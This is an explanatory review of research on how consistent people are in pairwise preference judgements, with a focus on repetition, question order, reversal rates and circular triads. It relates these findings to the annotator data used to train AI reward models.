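# How Pair Arrangement, Repeated Sessions and Response Time Affect the Consistency of Human Preference Judgements

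## What is a pairwise preference judgement, and how is its consistency measured?

A pairwise preference judgement is a person's answer to a pairwise comparison, a question that shows two options and asks which one they prefer. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) traces the method to Ramon Llull, who proposed in the thirteenth century that voters judge candidates two at a time. In the 1920s the psychologist Louis Thurstone turned it into a way of measuring things that have no natural unit. Most people find it easier to compare two things than to rank twenty, but people who answer many comparisons sometimes contradict themselves. They pick A over B on Monday and B over A on Thursday, or they pick A over B, B over C, and then C over A. Researchers have asked whether the arrangement of the pairs, practice and repeated sittings change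 how often this happens, and whether response time is a sign of it.

Companies that build AI systems now collect such judgements in bulk from annotators, people paid or recruited to judge AI outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to AI answers. The question was whether the AI knew who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, since political positions change. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

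That choice becomes one training example. Developers gather many thousands of them and use them to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, or score. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers that annotators chose tend to score higher than the answers they rejected. The developers then train the AI system itself to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because the scores are learned entirely from annotators' comparisons, inconsistencies in those comparisons can carry over into the scores.

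### From choices to scores

The usual bridge between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If option A has score $s_A$ and option B has score $s_B$, the probability that a person chooses A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. According to *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012), Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, but Ernst Zermelo had reached it in 1929. Thurstone's model is similar but uses the normal curve instead of the logistic curve. In both models, only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Cattelan points out that two people can therefore give identical answers even if one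 likes every option and the other likes none.

Under this formula, people can contradict themselves even when their preferences are stable. Suppose a person has fixed scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and each answer is a fresh draw at the odds above. Asked twice about A and B, this person gives two different answers 39% of the time. Asked once about each of the three pairs, they produce a loop 13% of the time, so a single loop is poor evidence that someone lacks a settled order of preference. The model does rule out a loop in the odds themselves. If A is more likely to be chosen than B, and B than C, then A must be more likely to be chosen than C. Real preferences need not follow this rule. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, describes human preferences as often circular but still uses Bradley–Terry as an approximation.

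When the data come from many people, these probabilities don't show how consistent each person is. Cattelan analysed the choices of 303 Vienna students among six universities for a semester abroad, and estimated a 66% probability that a student would prefer London to Paris. Each student might choose London about two thirds of the time, or two thirds of them might always choose London and the rest always Paris. The estimate would be the same in both cases, and only asking the same students again could distinguish them.

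### Three ways to be consistent

Two terms describe how researchers organise the questions. A comparison block is a set of pairwise comparisons that one person receives together, usually over a common set of options. A session is one sitting, and repeated sessions lie hours or days apart. Do, LaViola and McMahan (2020), in *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception*, gave each of 16 participants four blocks. In each block the participant saw a virtual object on a phone screen in two colours at a time and tapped the copy that looked nearer. Twelve colours make 66 pairs, so each person answered 264 comparisons. (This is a judgement of distance and not of taste, but the method is the same.)

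The most direct way to check consistency is to repeat a pair and see whether the judgement stays the same. The reversal rate is the share of repeated comparisons in which the second judgement differs from the first. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who had judged pairs of AI answers judged 75 of the pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. The other 24 were not necessarily all switches from one answer to the other, because the scale also offered "about the same".

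Transitivity is consistency across different pairs, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Three comparisons that violate it form a circular triad. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) recommends checking for transitivity partly because it takes little extra work. Repeating a comparison takes up the annotator's time on items they have already judged, and they may be tired or careless the second time, whereas circular triads can appear among judgements they were making anyway.

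The remaining check is to show the same pair with left and right swapped. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI answers in ten Indian languages, did this for 10% of its pairs and found the judgements consistent more than 90% of the time on average. Counting how often people choose each side is weaker evidence. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) favoured the second answer by 5.1 percentage points, but stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Swapping a pair rules out this explanation because the two answers stay the same.

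Swapping a pair's layout also repeats the pair, however, so a changed answer can be harder to interpret. Someone who always chooses the left option gives the same answer whenever a pair returns in its original layout and the opposite answer whenever it returns swapped, whereas someone who answers at random changes their answer half the time in either layout. To distinguish a habit of choosing one side from general inconsistency, an experimenter needs repeats in both the original and swapped layouts.

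A judge can also give stable answers across repeats without being free of loops, or the reverse. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two imaginary judges. One draws a new random ranking for each session and answers strictly by it, so its answers contain no loops within a session but are not stable across sessions. The other has fixed circular preferences and gives the same circular answers every time. The paper tests language models, but the argument applies equally to people.

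All these checks need more answers than a ranking strictly requires. *Axiomatizations of inconsistency indices for triads* (2018) notes that n − 1 well-chosen comparisons are enough to rank n options, and a person who answers only those cannot contradict themselves. The checks also need a record of who answered. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, advise storing the observer and the session with every answer. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the available AI preference datasets typically hold the prompt, the two answers and the label, often with a timestamp, but do not reliably identify the annotator. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, add that in the more widely used datasets the same person rarely judges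 the same output twice.

### Agreement and correctness are something else

AI researchers usually report agreement between people. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper also reports Fleiss' kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. If the two labels are used equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.428, which matches the reported value.

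We can infer almost nothing from this figure about how consistent any one expert is. If all the experts had the same preferences but each answered contrary to them 17% of the time, two experts would agree in about 71% of cases. Experts who were perfectly consistent but had different preferences could produce the same figure.

Pooling judgements from several annotators can create loops that appear in no single annotator's judgements. If three annotators rank three answers as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, each ranking is transitive, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Do and colleagues point out that participants can also agree closely with one another while each gives circular answers, provided they share the same loops.

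Consistent answers can still be wrong. An annotator who chose "Jacob Zuma" every time the pair came up, on either side of the screen, would pass the repeat and swap checks but be wrong about who is president. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which an annotator takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and applies that reading faithfully. The answers are stable and reflect a real preference, but not the one the developers meant to ask about. Consistency gets so much attention partly because it can be measured without knowing the correct answer, and questions of taste may not have one.

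### Counting loops

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published the standard measure of circularity in 1940. It applies when one person has compared every option with every other and picked a winner each time. The three comparisons among any three options can come out in eight ways. In six of these, one option wins twice, another wins once and the third never wins, which makes a ranking. In the other two, each option wins once, which makes a loop, called a circular triad. Someone who answers at random therefore produces a circular triad one time in four.

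There is no need to inspect the triads one by one. Each loop-free triad contains exactly one option that beats both others, and an option with $w$ wins in total plays that part in $w(w-1)/2$ triads. Adding these up over all options gives the number of loop-free triads. Subtracting that from the total number of triads leaves the number of circular ones, $T$:

$$T = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_i \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}$$

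Kendall's coefficient of consistency compares $T$ with the largest number of loops that n options allow:

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}, \qquad T_{\max} = \begin{cases} n(n^2-4)/24 & \text{for even } n \\ n(n^2-1)/24 & \text{for odd } n \end{cases}$$

A coefficient of 1 means no loops, and 0 means as many as possible.

In the original paper's worked example, the judge was a dog choosing among six foods, which form 15 pairs and 20 triads. The University of Tübingen reproduces the example in the documentation of its statistical software.

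| Food | Wins | Triads in which it beats both others |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | 4 | 6 |
| Chocolate | 4 | 6 |
| Biscuit | 2 | 1 |
| Pear | 2 | 1 |
| Cheese | 2 | 1 |
| Apple | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 15 |

Of the 20 triads, 15 are loop-free and 5 are circular. Six options can produce at most 8 circular triads, which happens when the wins are spread as evenly as possible (three options with 3 wins and three with 2). The coefficient is therefore 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. Random answers produce 20 × ¼ = 5 circular triads on average, the same number as the dog's, so "moderate consistency", the description in a documentation comment, is too generous.

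Random answers give an average coefficient above zero, and that average depends on the number of options. By the formulas above, it is 3/(n + 2) for even n and 3/(n + 1) for odd n, which gives 0.75 for three options, 0.375 for six and 0.21 for twelve. The participants of Do and colleagues, who compared twelve colours, averaged between 0.31 and 0.43 on the four objects. These averages are lower than the dog's score but, unlike it, they are better than chance. Coefficients from blocks of different sizes are not comparable without a correction for chance.

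The coefficient is also a bad guide to how many answers were anomalous. Four of the dog's five loops contain the same anomalous choice, apple over meat, when meat beat everything else and apple lost to everything else. Reversing that one answer leaves a single loop and raises the coefficient to 0.875. But if a person with a clean ranking reverses their answer on two neighbouring items, no loop appears, because the result is another clean ranking. Counting loops therefore misses the change, though repeating the pair could reveal it.

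Many annotation tasks let people call two answers equally good, but Kendall's formulas do not cover such ties. Kułakowski shows that with four options, at most 2 of the 4 triads can be inconsistent without ties, but all 4 can be inconsistent with them. Ties also change the chance level. By the count in Amidei, random answers to three comparisons are transitive 75% of the time when people must choose, and 48% of the time when they may declare a tie.

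### When people also state how much

Several experiments on question order come from decision analysis and report another measure, the consistency ratio. It belongs to the analytic hierarchy process, a decision-making method that Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. A person says which option they prefer and how strongly, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme preference). The method treats these numbers as ratios, so if A is 2 times as good as B, and B is 3 times as good as C, then A should be 6 times as good as C.

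The analyst puts the answers into an n × n table and computes its principal eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, which equals n when all the ratios are consistent with one another and exceeds n when they are not. The consistency index is $(\lambda_{\max} - n)/(n - 1)$. Dividing it by the average index of randomly filled tables of the same size gives the consistency ratio. Unlike Kendall's coefficient, the consistency ratio is lower when answers are more consistent. A ratio of 0 is perfect, 1 is typical of random answers, and the customary upper limit is 0.10.

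Suppose the person in the example says that A is only 2 times as good as C. The eigenvalue is then 3.14 and the index 0.068. Saaty's random average for three options is 0.58, so the ratio is 0.12 and the answers fail. Yet the person put A above B, B above C and A above C, which contains no loop. Someone with a clear order of preference can therefore get a poor consistency ratio by using the numbers clumsily. *The number of circular triads in a pairwise comparison matrix* adapts Kendall and Babington Smith's test to Saaty's tables to check separately whether the order contains loops.

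## Why does the same person answer the same comparison differently?

Suppose an annotator picks answer A over answer B on Monday, then picks B when shown the same pair later. Researchers offer four explanations. The annotator may have preferred A all along but misread an answer or clicked the wrong button the second time. They may have changed their mind. They may have had no preference on Monday and formed one only because they were asked for one. Or they may have found the two answers about equally good and deliberately chosen each one once.

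Anyone using the answers needs to know which of the four causes led to a reversal. Asking again and taking the majority answer corrects slips, but it doesn't help if the preference has changed since the first answer. A single reversal looks the same whatever its cause, so experimenters repeat pairs many times and vary the time between repetitions.

| Explanation | Repeats spread through one sitting | Announced repeats, one straight after another | Longer gaps |
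|---|---|---|---|
| Random error around a stable preference | Steady rate of reversals, higher for close options | Few, unless the person works out each answer afresh | No effect |
| Real change of mind | Few reversals | Almost none | More reversals |
| Preference formed while answering | More reversals early, fewer later | Few, because the first answer settles the matter | Depends on whether the new preference lasts |
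| Deliberate randomising | Many reversals for close options, few for others | Many for close options | No effect |

### What error alone would produce

The simplest error model gives a person a fixed order of preference. Each answer departs from that order with the same probability $e$, and an error on one answer has no bearing on the others. If the person answers the same pair twice, the answers differ when exactly one of them is wrong:

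$$P(\text{reversal}) = e(1-e) + (1-e)e = 2e(1-e)$$

Now let the true order be A, B, C, and let the person answer each of the three pairs once. Errors can produce a loop in two ways. The person may err only on A against C, which gives A over B, B over C and C over A. Or they may err on both of the other pairs and get A against C right, which gives the opposite loop. Any other combination of errors produces a ranking, though possibly a wrong one. Adding the two cases gives

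$$P(\text{loop}) = e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

So the model predicts half as many loops as reversals. A reversal rate of 32% implies $e = 0.20$ and loops in 16% of triples. The equation also allows $e = 0.80$, but that would mean the person is wrong most of the time. At $e = 0.50$ the answers are random, and the formulas give the expected rates of 50% for reversals and 25% for loops.

The same share of judgements, 32%, changed in the memory-aware reward modelling study. This does not show that the participants had an error rate of 0.20, because the scale allowed ties and participants could have changed their minds in the three days between the two rounds.

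If the ratio isn't one half, at least one assumption is wrong, but it could be any of several. Loops can be less than half as common as reversals because A and C are further apart in value than the neighbouring pairs, so people make fewer errors when comparing them. The Bradley–Terry person with scores of 2, 1 and 0 reverses 33% of the time, averaged over the three pairs, but forms loops only 13% of the time. A change of mind between sittings also lowers the ratio, because it adds reversals without adding loops within either sitting.

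An excess of loops could come from preferences that really are circular, but it could also come from memory or unequal errors. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will rarely reverse, even if the first answer was a slip. To illustrate unequal errors, *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) describes a hypothetical person with one fixed order who errs 10% of the time on each of the neighbouring pairs and 30% of the time on the outer pair. By the reasoning above, this person produces loops in 25% of triples, as often as someone tossing coins, but has an average reversal rate of only 26%. Nearly all the loops also run in the same direction, a pattern that some researchers once took as proof of circular preferences.

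### Separating error from a change of mind

Birnbaum's true-and-error model allows each pair to have its own error rate and true preferences to change over time. It requires every pair to appear at least twice in each short sitting. The model assumes that a person's true preferences don't change during a sitting, so it counts any reversal within a sitting as an error. A reversal between sittings could be an error or a real change in preference.

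For a single pair, let $p$ be the share of sittings in which the person truly prefers X to Y, and let $e$ be the error rate for that pair. Then

$$\begin{aligned} P(\text{X both times}) &= p(1-e)^2 + (1-p)e^2 \\ P(\text{Y both times}) &= pe^2 + (1-p)(1-e)^2 \\ P(\text{one of each}) &= 2e(1-e) \end{aligned}$$

The last line doesn't contain $p$, so reversals within sittings are enough to estimate the error rate. The other two lines then give the true preferences. Suppose two people each choose X half the time over 30 sittings. One always gives the same answer twice within a sitting, so they make no errors and change their mind between sittings. The other gives two different answers in half the sittings, which is what guessing would produce, so we can't tell from the data whether they have a preference.

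With three options there are eight possible patterns of true preference: six transitive rankings and two loops. Two rounds of answers to the three pairs can combine in 64 ways. The analyst finds the error rates and pattern shares that best fit how often each combination occurs, then repeats the fit with both loops excluded. If the second fit is significantly worse, transitive preferences plus error are a poor explanation of the answers.

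*Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) applied this method to 100 people who had chosen between gambles. For one set of three gambles, the estimated error rates were 26%, 10% and 12%, each with wide uncertainty. In that set, 26 people gave the same circular pattern of choices both times, whereas the simplest model with $e = 0.20$ predicts that fewer than 2% of people would. Under the true-and-error model, an estimated 51% of people had a truly circular preference. The model fitted that set poorly, so this estimate is unreliable, but the 26 repeated patterns are hard to explain as errors.

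The 2021 experiment collected enough answers to study people one at a time. The payout of each gamble depended on whether a marble drawn from an urn was red, white or blue, with equal chances. In one set the prizes were:

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $15 | $15 | $3 |
| Y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Z | $27 | $5 | $5 |

Gamble X beats Y on two colours, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. Someone who always takes the gamble that wins on more colours will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, which forms a loop. The gambles were designed to provoke such loops, so we can't use the results to estimate how common loops are in ordinary choices.

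Birnbaum tested 24 undergraduates and excluded two whose answers looked random. The other 22 judged twelve pairs from four such sets. Each pair appeared 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions, with the positions swapped. The "sessions" were really blocks of comparisons. Participants finished all 30 within two hours, so the experiment can't show how answers change overnight.

Participants reversed 13.5% of their answers within a block and 18.1% between blocks. If all pairs had the same error rate, the first figure would imply an $e$ of about 0.07, and most of the reversals between blocks would have happened without any change in preference. But for 21 of the 22 participants, reversals tended to become more frequent as the blocks got further apart. Independent errors around a fixed preference would not produce that pattern, so some preferences seem to have drifted in under two hours.

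Twenty of the 22 had a ranking as their most common pattern. Even so, seven showed statistically significant loops at least some of the time. One of them wavered for 21 blocks and then, in the last eight, gave the same circular answers to every set without a single reversal. That person became perfectly consistent on repeats and completely circular at the same time. (Response times offer another way to check whether a loop is real.)

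Some participants in the experiment may also have formed their preferences while answering. As a check on attention, each block included two pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. The better gamble paid $10, $9 or $8 depending on the colour, and the other always paid $8. Five participants chose the worse gamble in such pairs more than half the time. Two of them did so every time, yet they gave the same answer on 99% of repeats. Birnbaum suggests that they adopted a rule of always taking the safe gamble because all the main questions paired a safer gamble with a riskier one.

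This explanation was proposed after the fact, and nobody asked the five participants how they were choosing. If it is right, a preference formed during the task can still look stable. An annotator who decides after a few pairs to always choose the longer answer would also pass a repeat check. Whether people become more consistent as they go, as is usually predicted, is a question for studies of practice.

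### Switching on purpose

The true-and-error model treats all reversals within a sitting as errors, even intentional ones. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) looked for intentional switching by comparing repeats that people expected with repeats they didn't.

The experimenters gave 80 students ten choices between lotteries, each with four equally likely prizes. Some choices were easy, such as a lottery paying 23, 23, 30 or 30 tokens against a clearly less attractive one paying 5, 5, 5 or 31. Others were hard, such as 38, 38, 38 or 77 against 16, 16, 94 or 94. In the first part, each choice appeared three times among other questions, without warning. In a later part, seven of the choices appeared three times in a row, and the experimenters told participants this in advance. They paid for only one randomly selected round from these parts, so participants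 had no reason to build up a portfolio of different lotteries.

When repeats were spaced out, 90% of participants gave different answers to the same question at least once, compared with 71% when repeats were immediate. Nearly all of the inconsistency was on the hard questions, with between a third and a half of participants inconsistent on each one. These percentages count people who switched at least once and are not reversal rates, so they can't be used in the formula above.

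Agranov and Ortoleva attribute most of the inconsistency to deliberate randomising, because people whose tastes drift or who make occasional misjudgements should have little reason to switch when the same question reappears seconds later. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of those who had switched on immediate repeats said they had done it on purpose, and 12% said they had changed their minds. One participant wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try". In a fourth, spaced presentation, participants could pay one token (five cents) for a coin toss, and 29% did so at least once.

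Response times fit this account. When hard questions were repeated immediately, the median participant took 7 seconds over the first answer and 2 seconds over each of the next two, barely enough time to move the mouse. Participants seem to have decided on all three answers at once. When the repeats were spaced out, the third answer still took 6 seconds.

Shorter experiments found the same behaviour outside the original setting. With prizes ten times larger, 13 of 26 students changed their answers across immediate repeats of a hard lottery question. So did 34% of students choosing between payments now and in two weeks, and 42% of those choosing how to share money with others.

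*Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, a later study by Adamo and Coricelli, repeated the experiment with 49 students and recorded their mouse movements. For each answer, the students started at the bottom of the screen and moved the mouse to one of two lotteries in the top corners. A path that bends towards the other lottery before turning back suggests that the person felt pulled both ways. The researchers measured the area between each path and a straight line. They found inconsistency in 84% of participants when repeats were spaced and 65% when they were immediate.

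With spaced repeats, the paths were as curved on the third presentation as on the first, as if people were weighing up the lotteries again each time. With immediate repeats, the paths straightened sharply after the first answer, as if people were carrying out a plan. This supports deliberate switching on immediate repeats. The evidence from spaced repeats is less clear. Among the 37 participants who never switched on a question with a plainly better lottery, the paths looked much the same whether or not they switched. Adamo and Coricelli take this as a sign of intention, but finding no difference in such a small group is weak evidence. People who switched on hard questions in one condition were no more likely to do so in the other, whereas the original experiment had found a modest link. The researchers call their comparison of a noise model with a deliberate model inconclusive.

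The main challenge comes from Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), who point out in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* that the lotteries in the original experiment had closer average payouts on hard questions than on easy ones. The difference was at most 7.25 tokens on hard questions and at least 15 on easy ones. Ordinary error models also predict more inconsistency when options are close, so the contrast between hard and easy questions does not favour deliberate randomising over ordinary error.

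In their own experiment, 103 students answered 37 lottery pairs four times each, with the repeats spread out. The same students then chose a mixture of the two lotteries directly, by picking an urn of four balls in which anywhere from none to all four stood for the first lottery. If people had been randomising on purpose, their earlier answers should resemble the mixtures they chose. In the 945 cases where someone chose a real mixture, the proportions matched exactly only 15% of the time, far below the 40% or so expected if the person had drawn each answer at random from the chosen urn. In 61% of the cases, the person had given the same answer all four times.

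Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that people sometimes like to randomise when offered the chance. In another of their experiments, though, only 4.5% of participants' choices were for a coin toss that cost money. The evidence for deliberate switching is therefore good when repeats are announced and immediate, but weak when they are unannounced and spread through a task, which is closer to what an annotator would meet. For unannounced repeats, the better-supported explanation is that people make errors, and make them more often when the options are more closely matched. None of these experiments used AI answers, so how often annotators switch on purpose is still unknown.

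### Loops that come from pooling people

All four explanations concern one person's answers. When researchers pool answers from many people, loops can also appear because people rank the options differently, as in the earlier example of three annotators. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reports such loops in an experiment where 31 people chose once between the snacks in every possible pair of 17. The majority preferences run in a circle in 4% of the 680 possible triples of snacks.

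In one of these triples, 58.1% preferred M&M's to Fruit Snacks, 58.1% preferred Fruit Snacks to Reese's, and 58.1% preferred Reese's to M&M's. Each majority is 18 of 31 people, for a total of 54 votes. A person with a consistent ranking must agree with one or two of the three majorities, because agreeing with none or all three would be a loop. If 23 people agreed with two and 8 agreed with one, that would give the 54 votes, and some combinations of their rankings would put exactly 18 in each majority. The group could therefore produce this loop even if every person in it had a consistent ranking.

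That doesn't prove every person was free of loops, but there is separate evidence that their tastes differed. The same people said ten times whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. 26 of the 31 never changed their answer about either Fruit Snacks or M&M's. Nine of them put Fruit Snacks above the bar and M&M's below it, and six did the opposite. Si concludes that differences in taste are enough to explain the pooled loops.

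Pooling can hide loops too. In an example from Birnbaum, a third of the group has one circular preference, a third has the opposite one, and a third ranks the options X, Y, Z. Two thirds of the group then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and X to Z in the separate comparisons, so the pooled data look orderly even though most of the group has circular preferences. Pooling one person's answers from different days can also make that person appear circular if they rank the options consistently each day but change the ranking between days.

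## Does the order of pairs change how consistent people are?

In the simplest error model, a mistake on one pair doesn't affect the next. That assumption is doubtful when consecutive pairs share an option. An annotator who compares answers A and B, then A and C, only needs to read C for the second comparison and can remember what they thought of A. But if they misread A, they may carry the mistake into the second comparison.

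Repeating a mistake across comparisons can make someone look more consistent. Suppose an annotator prefers answer A to B, and B to C. If they overlook the best part of A when comparing it with C, but notice it when comparing it with B, they choose C over A, A over B, and B over C, which is a loop. If they overlook it both times, they choose B over A, C over A, and B over C, which is a consistent ranking but puts their favourite answer last. So showing all of A's comparisons together could reduce loops without making the answers more accurate.

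### Spacing options apart or keeping them together

The most obvious order takes one option, compares it with all the others, and then moves on to the next option. In 1934 R. T. Ross published a set of orders designed to do the opposite. They space the appearances of each option as far apart as possible, and they put each option on the left about as often as on the right. Researchers still use them, and a free software package, *ross* (2019), generates them. With six options, the two orders look like this:

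| Order | The 15 pairs, left-hand option first |
|---|---|
| Sequential | AB, AC, AD, AE, AF, BC, BD, BE, BF, CD, CE, CF, DE, DF, EF |
| Ross | AB, FD, EA, CB, EF, AC, BD, FA, DC, EB, AD, CE, BF, DE, CF |

In the sequential order, 11 of the 14 steps from one pair to the next repeat an option from the previous pair, while none do in Ross's order. Each option appears in five comparisons. The sequential order always puts A on the left and F on the right, whereas Ross's order puts every option on the left two or three times.

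How evenly each option appears on the left and right affects how many loops a careless person produces. Someone who always picks the left-hand option in the sequential order will choose A over everything, B over everything except A, and so on, which gives a perfect ranking and a Kendall coefficient of 1. In Ross's order, the same habit gives three options 3 wins each and the other three 2 wins each. This produces eight loops, the most possible with six options, and a coefficient of 0.

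Few people are that careless, but some have milder habits. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI, and people chose the first-listed proposal 55.8% of the time. A sequential order can make part of such a habit look like consistency, so it is risky to compare loop counts between orders that differ in how evenly they place each item on the two sides.

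Some researchers deliberately repeat an option from one pair to the next. In educational comparative judgement, teachers compare two pieces of student work at a time instead of marking each one. In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012), 23 geography teachers and examiners made 3,519 judgements of 564 essays. From the fourth round on, the pairs formed a chain, in which the second essay of one pair became the first essay of the next. The essays were up to two pages long and the median judgement took 133 seconds, so judges saved time by having only one new essay to read per pair.

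The resulting ranking had a reliability of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this doesn't show that chaining is harmless. The study had no unchained group for comparison, and the software began chaining in the same round that it began choosing essays of similar quality. The statistical model behind the ranking also assumes that no judgement influences another, and chaining is more likely to violate this assumption than most arrangements are.

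The closest thing to a test of chaining is an experiment by Lilly (2009), in *Optimizing stimuli order in marketing experiments*. It used four orders, including Ross's order and the sequential order, which Lilly attributes to the psychologist Külpe. The 136 students, 34 for each order, rated the similarity of pairs of music dictionaries on a 20-point scale. They worked from short descriptions of six dictionaries, which differed in the number of entries, the amount of sheet music supplied and whether the book had defects. Lilly could check the ratings against these measurable differences. Afterwards, the students sorted their 15 pair cards from most to least similar and corrected any ratings they thought they could improve.

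| What the students did | Correlation with the real differences | Ratings they later changed |
|---|---|---|
| Followed Ross's order | 0.890 | 58% |
| Followed the sequential order | 0.885 | 60% |
| Looked through all the pairs, then chose their own order | 0.915 | 39% |
| Followed an order that at first hid differences in condition | 0.870 | 54% |

Spacing the options apart made almost no difference. Looking through all the options first seems to have helped, and the drop in later changes was statistically significant. Several students in the other three groups wrote that they felt they should judge more harshly as they went along, but nobody in the group that looked first did. People who don't know how much the options differ apparently have to work out their standard during the task.

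However, the students who looked ahead also chose their own order, so we can't tell which of the two helped. The students could also see their earlier ratings, and many of the changes were only one or two points, so a changed rating is not the same as a reversal. Finally, the students judged how similar two things were, not which one they preferred.

### Does any order produce fewer contradictions?

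The largest direct test is in *Analysis of pairwise comparison matrices* (Bozóki, Dezső and colleagues, 2013). They gave 227 business and economics students in Budapest two tasks. In one, the students said which of two countries on an imaginary map was larger and estimated how many times larger. In the other, they said which of two summer houses they liked more, and by how much. Each comparison had its own page in a booklet, and students could not turn back.

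The experiment varied the number of options (four, six or eight) and the order of the questions (sequential, random or Ross's). With two tasks, three sizes and three orders there were 18 subgroups, and the students filled in 454 tables altogether. The researchers had suspected that one of the orders, perhaps the sequential one, would lead to fewer inconsistencies. These are the average consistency ratios, where lower means more consistent and 0.10 is the customary limit:

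| Order | Houses: 4 | Houses: 6 | Houses: 8 | Maps: 4 | Maps: 6 | Maps: 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.081 | 0.108 | 0.125 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| Random | 0.104 | 0.095 | 0.120 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| Ross | 0.088 | 0.106 | 0.133 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| All orders | 0.091 | 0.103 | 0.126 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.014 |

No order did best at every size. The task mattered far more than the order, since the ratios for houses were around ten times those for maps. Circular triads were also about equally common in each order. Only 38 of the 454 tables contained any (13 from the sequential order, 11 from the random order and 14 from Ross's), which is between 7% and 9% of the tables for each order.

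The paper's regression found no clear effect of order on consistency. Ross's order gave a consistency ratio 4% higher than the random order, with a 95% interval from about 14% lower to 27% higher. For the sequential order, the estimate was 2% lower, plus or minus about 19%. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a 10% change in the consistency ratio.

Bozóki and colleagues also calculated inconsistency after each answer. With six options, it was zero after five answers, because five answers that link six options can't contradict one another. It then rose in almost a straight line until the fifteenth answer. Each further answer adds one more opportunity for conflict, so a constant amount of error per answer would produce a roughly straight line. If the students had become tired and careless, the line should have curved upwards, but the researchers found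 no significant curve. Inconsistency differed slightly between the orders in the partly filled tables, mainly on the map task, but not in the complete ones.

One weakness is that each combination of size and order seems to have gone to a single class, since there were nine combinations and nine class sessions. The paper reports that the researchers randomised which task each student did first, but not that they randomly assigned students to a question order. A difference between orders could therefore be a difference between classes. Still, differences between classes could have hidden a large effect of order only if they happened to cancel it at all three sizes.

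A conference paper on the analytic hierarchy process, *Significance of the Order of Pairwise Comparisons in AHP* (2022), reached a different conclusion. Its suggested order starts from a rough ranking of the options, and the expert compares the top option with the bottom one, then pairs that are nearly as far apart, and finally neighbours. Each expert chose five to seven criteria for a decision of their own and compared them three times, in the suggested order, a random order and the reverse of the suggested order. In most cases the suggested order gave a "slightly smaller" consistency ratio. After seeing all three sets of results, most experts also thought the one from the suggested order was the most adequate.

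This order could plausibly work because comparing the extremes first settles how large the largest number should be, which may help people choose numbers for the pairs in between. If so, the order could lower the consistency ratio without preventing any loops, because the ratio also rises when people rank the options without loops but choose numbers that don't fit together.

In principle, having the same person answer in all three orders is a better design than comparing different classes, because it removes differences between people. But the paper doesn't report the number of experts, the ratios or a statistical test, and it acknowledges that it was hard to collect enough data for statistically credible research. It also doesn't say whether the sequence of the three orders varied between experts. If it didn't, the suggested order may have benefited from less fatigue by coming first or from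 more practice by coming last.

The Budapest experiment therefore supports the stronger but limited causal claim that switching between a sequential, a random and a Ross order probably has no large effect on consistency. It doesn't refute the claim about rough rankings, because the students never used that kind of order. No study has tested that claim in a way that would let us estimate the size of the benefit.

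### Do more options mean more contradictions?

Adding options makes the task longer, so we might expect people to become less consistent. Four options make 6 pairs, six make 15, and eight make 28. In the Budapest experiment, the average consistency ratio for houses, which is higher when judgements are less consistent, rose from 0.091 with four options to 0.126 with eight. The estimated increase from the regression was about 16% per extra option.

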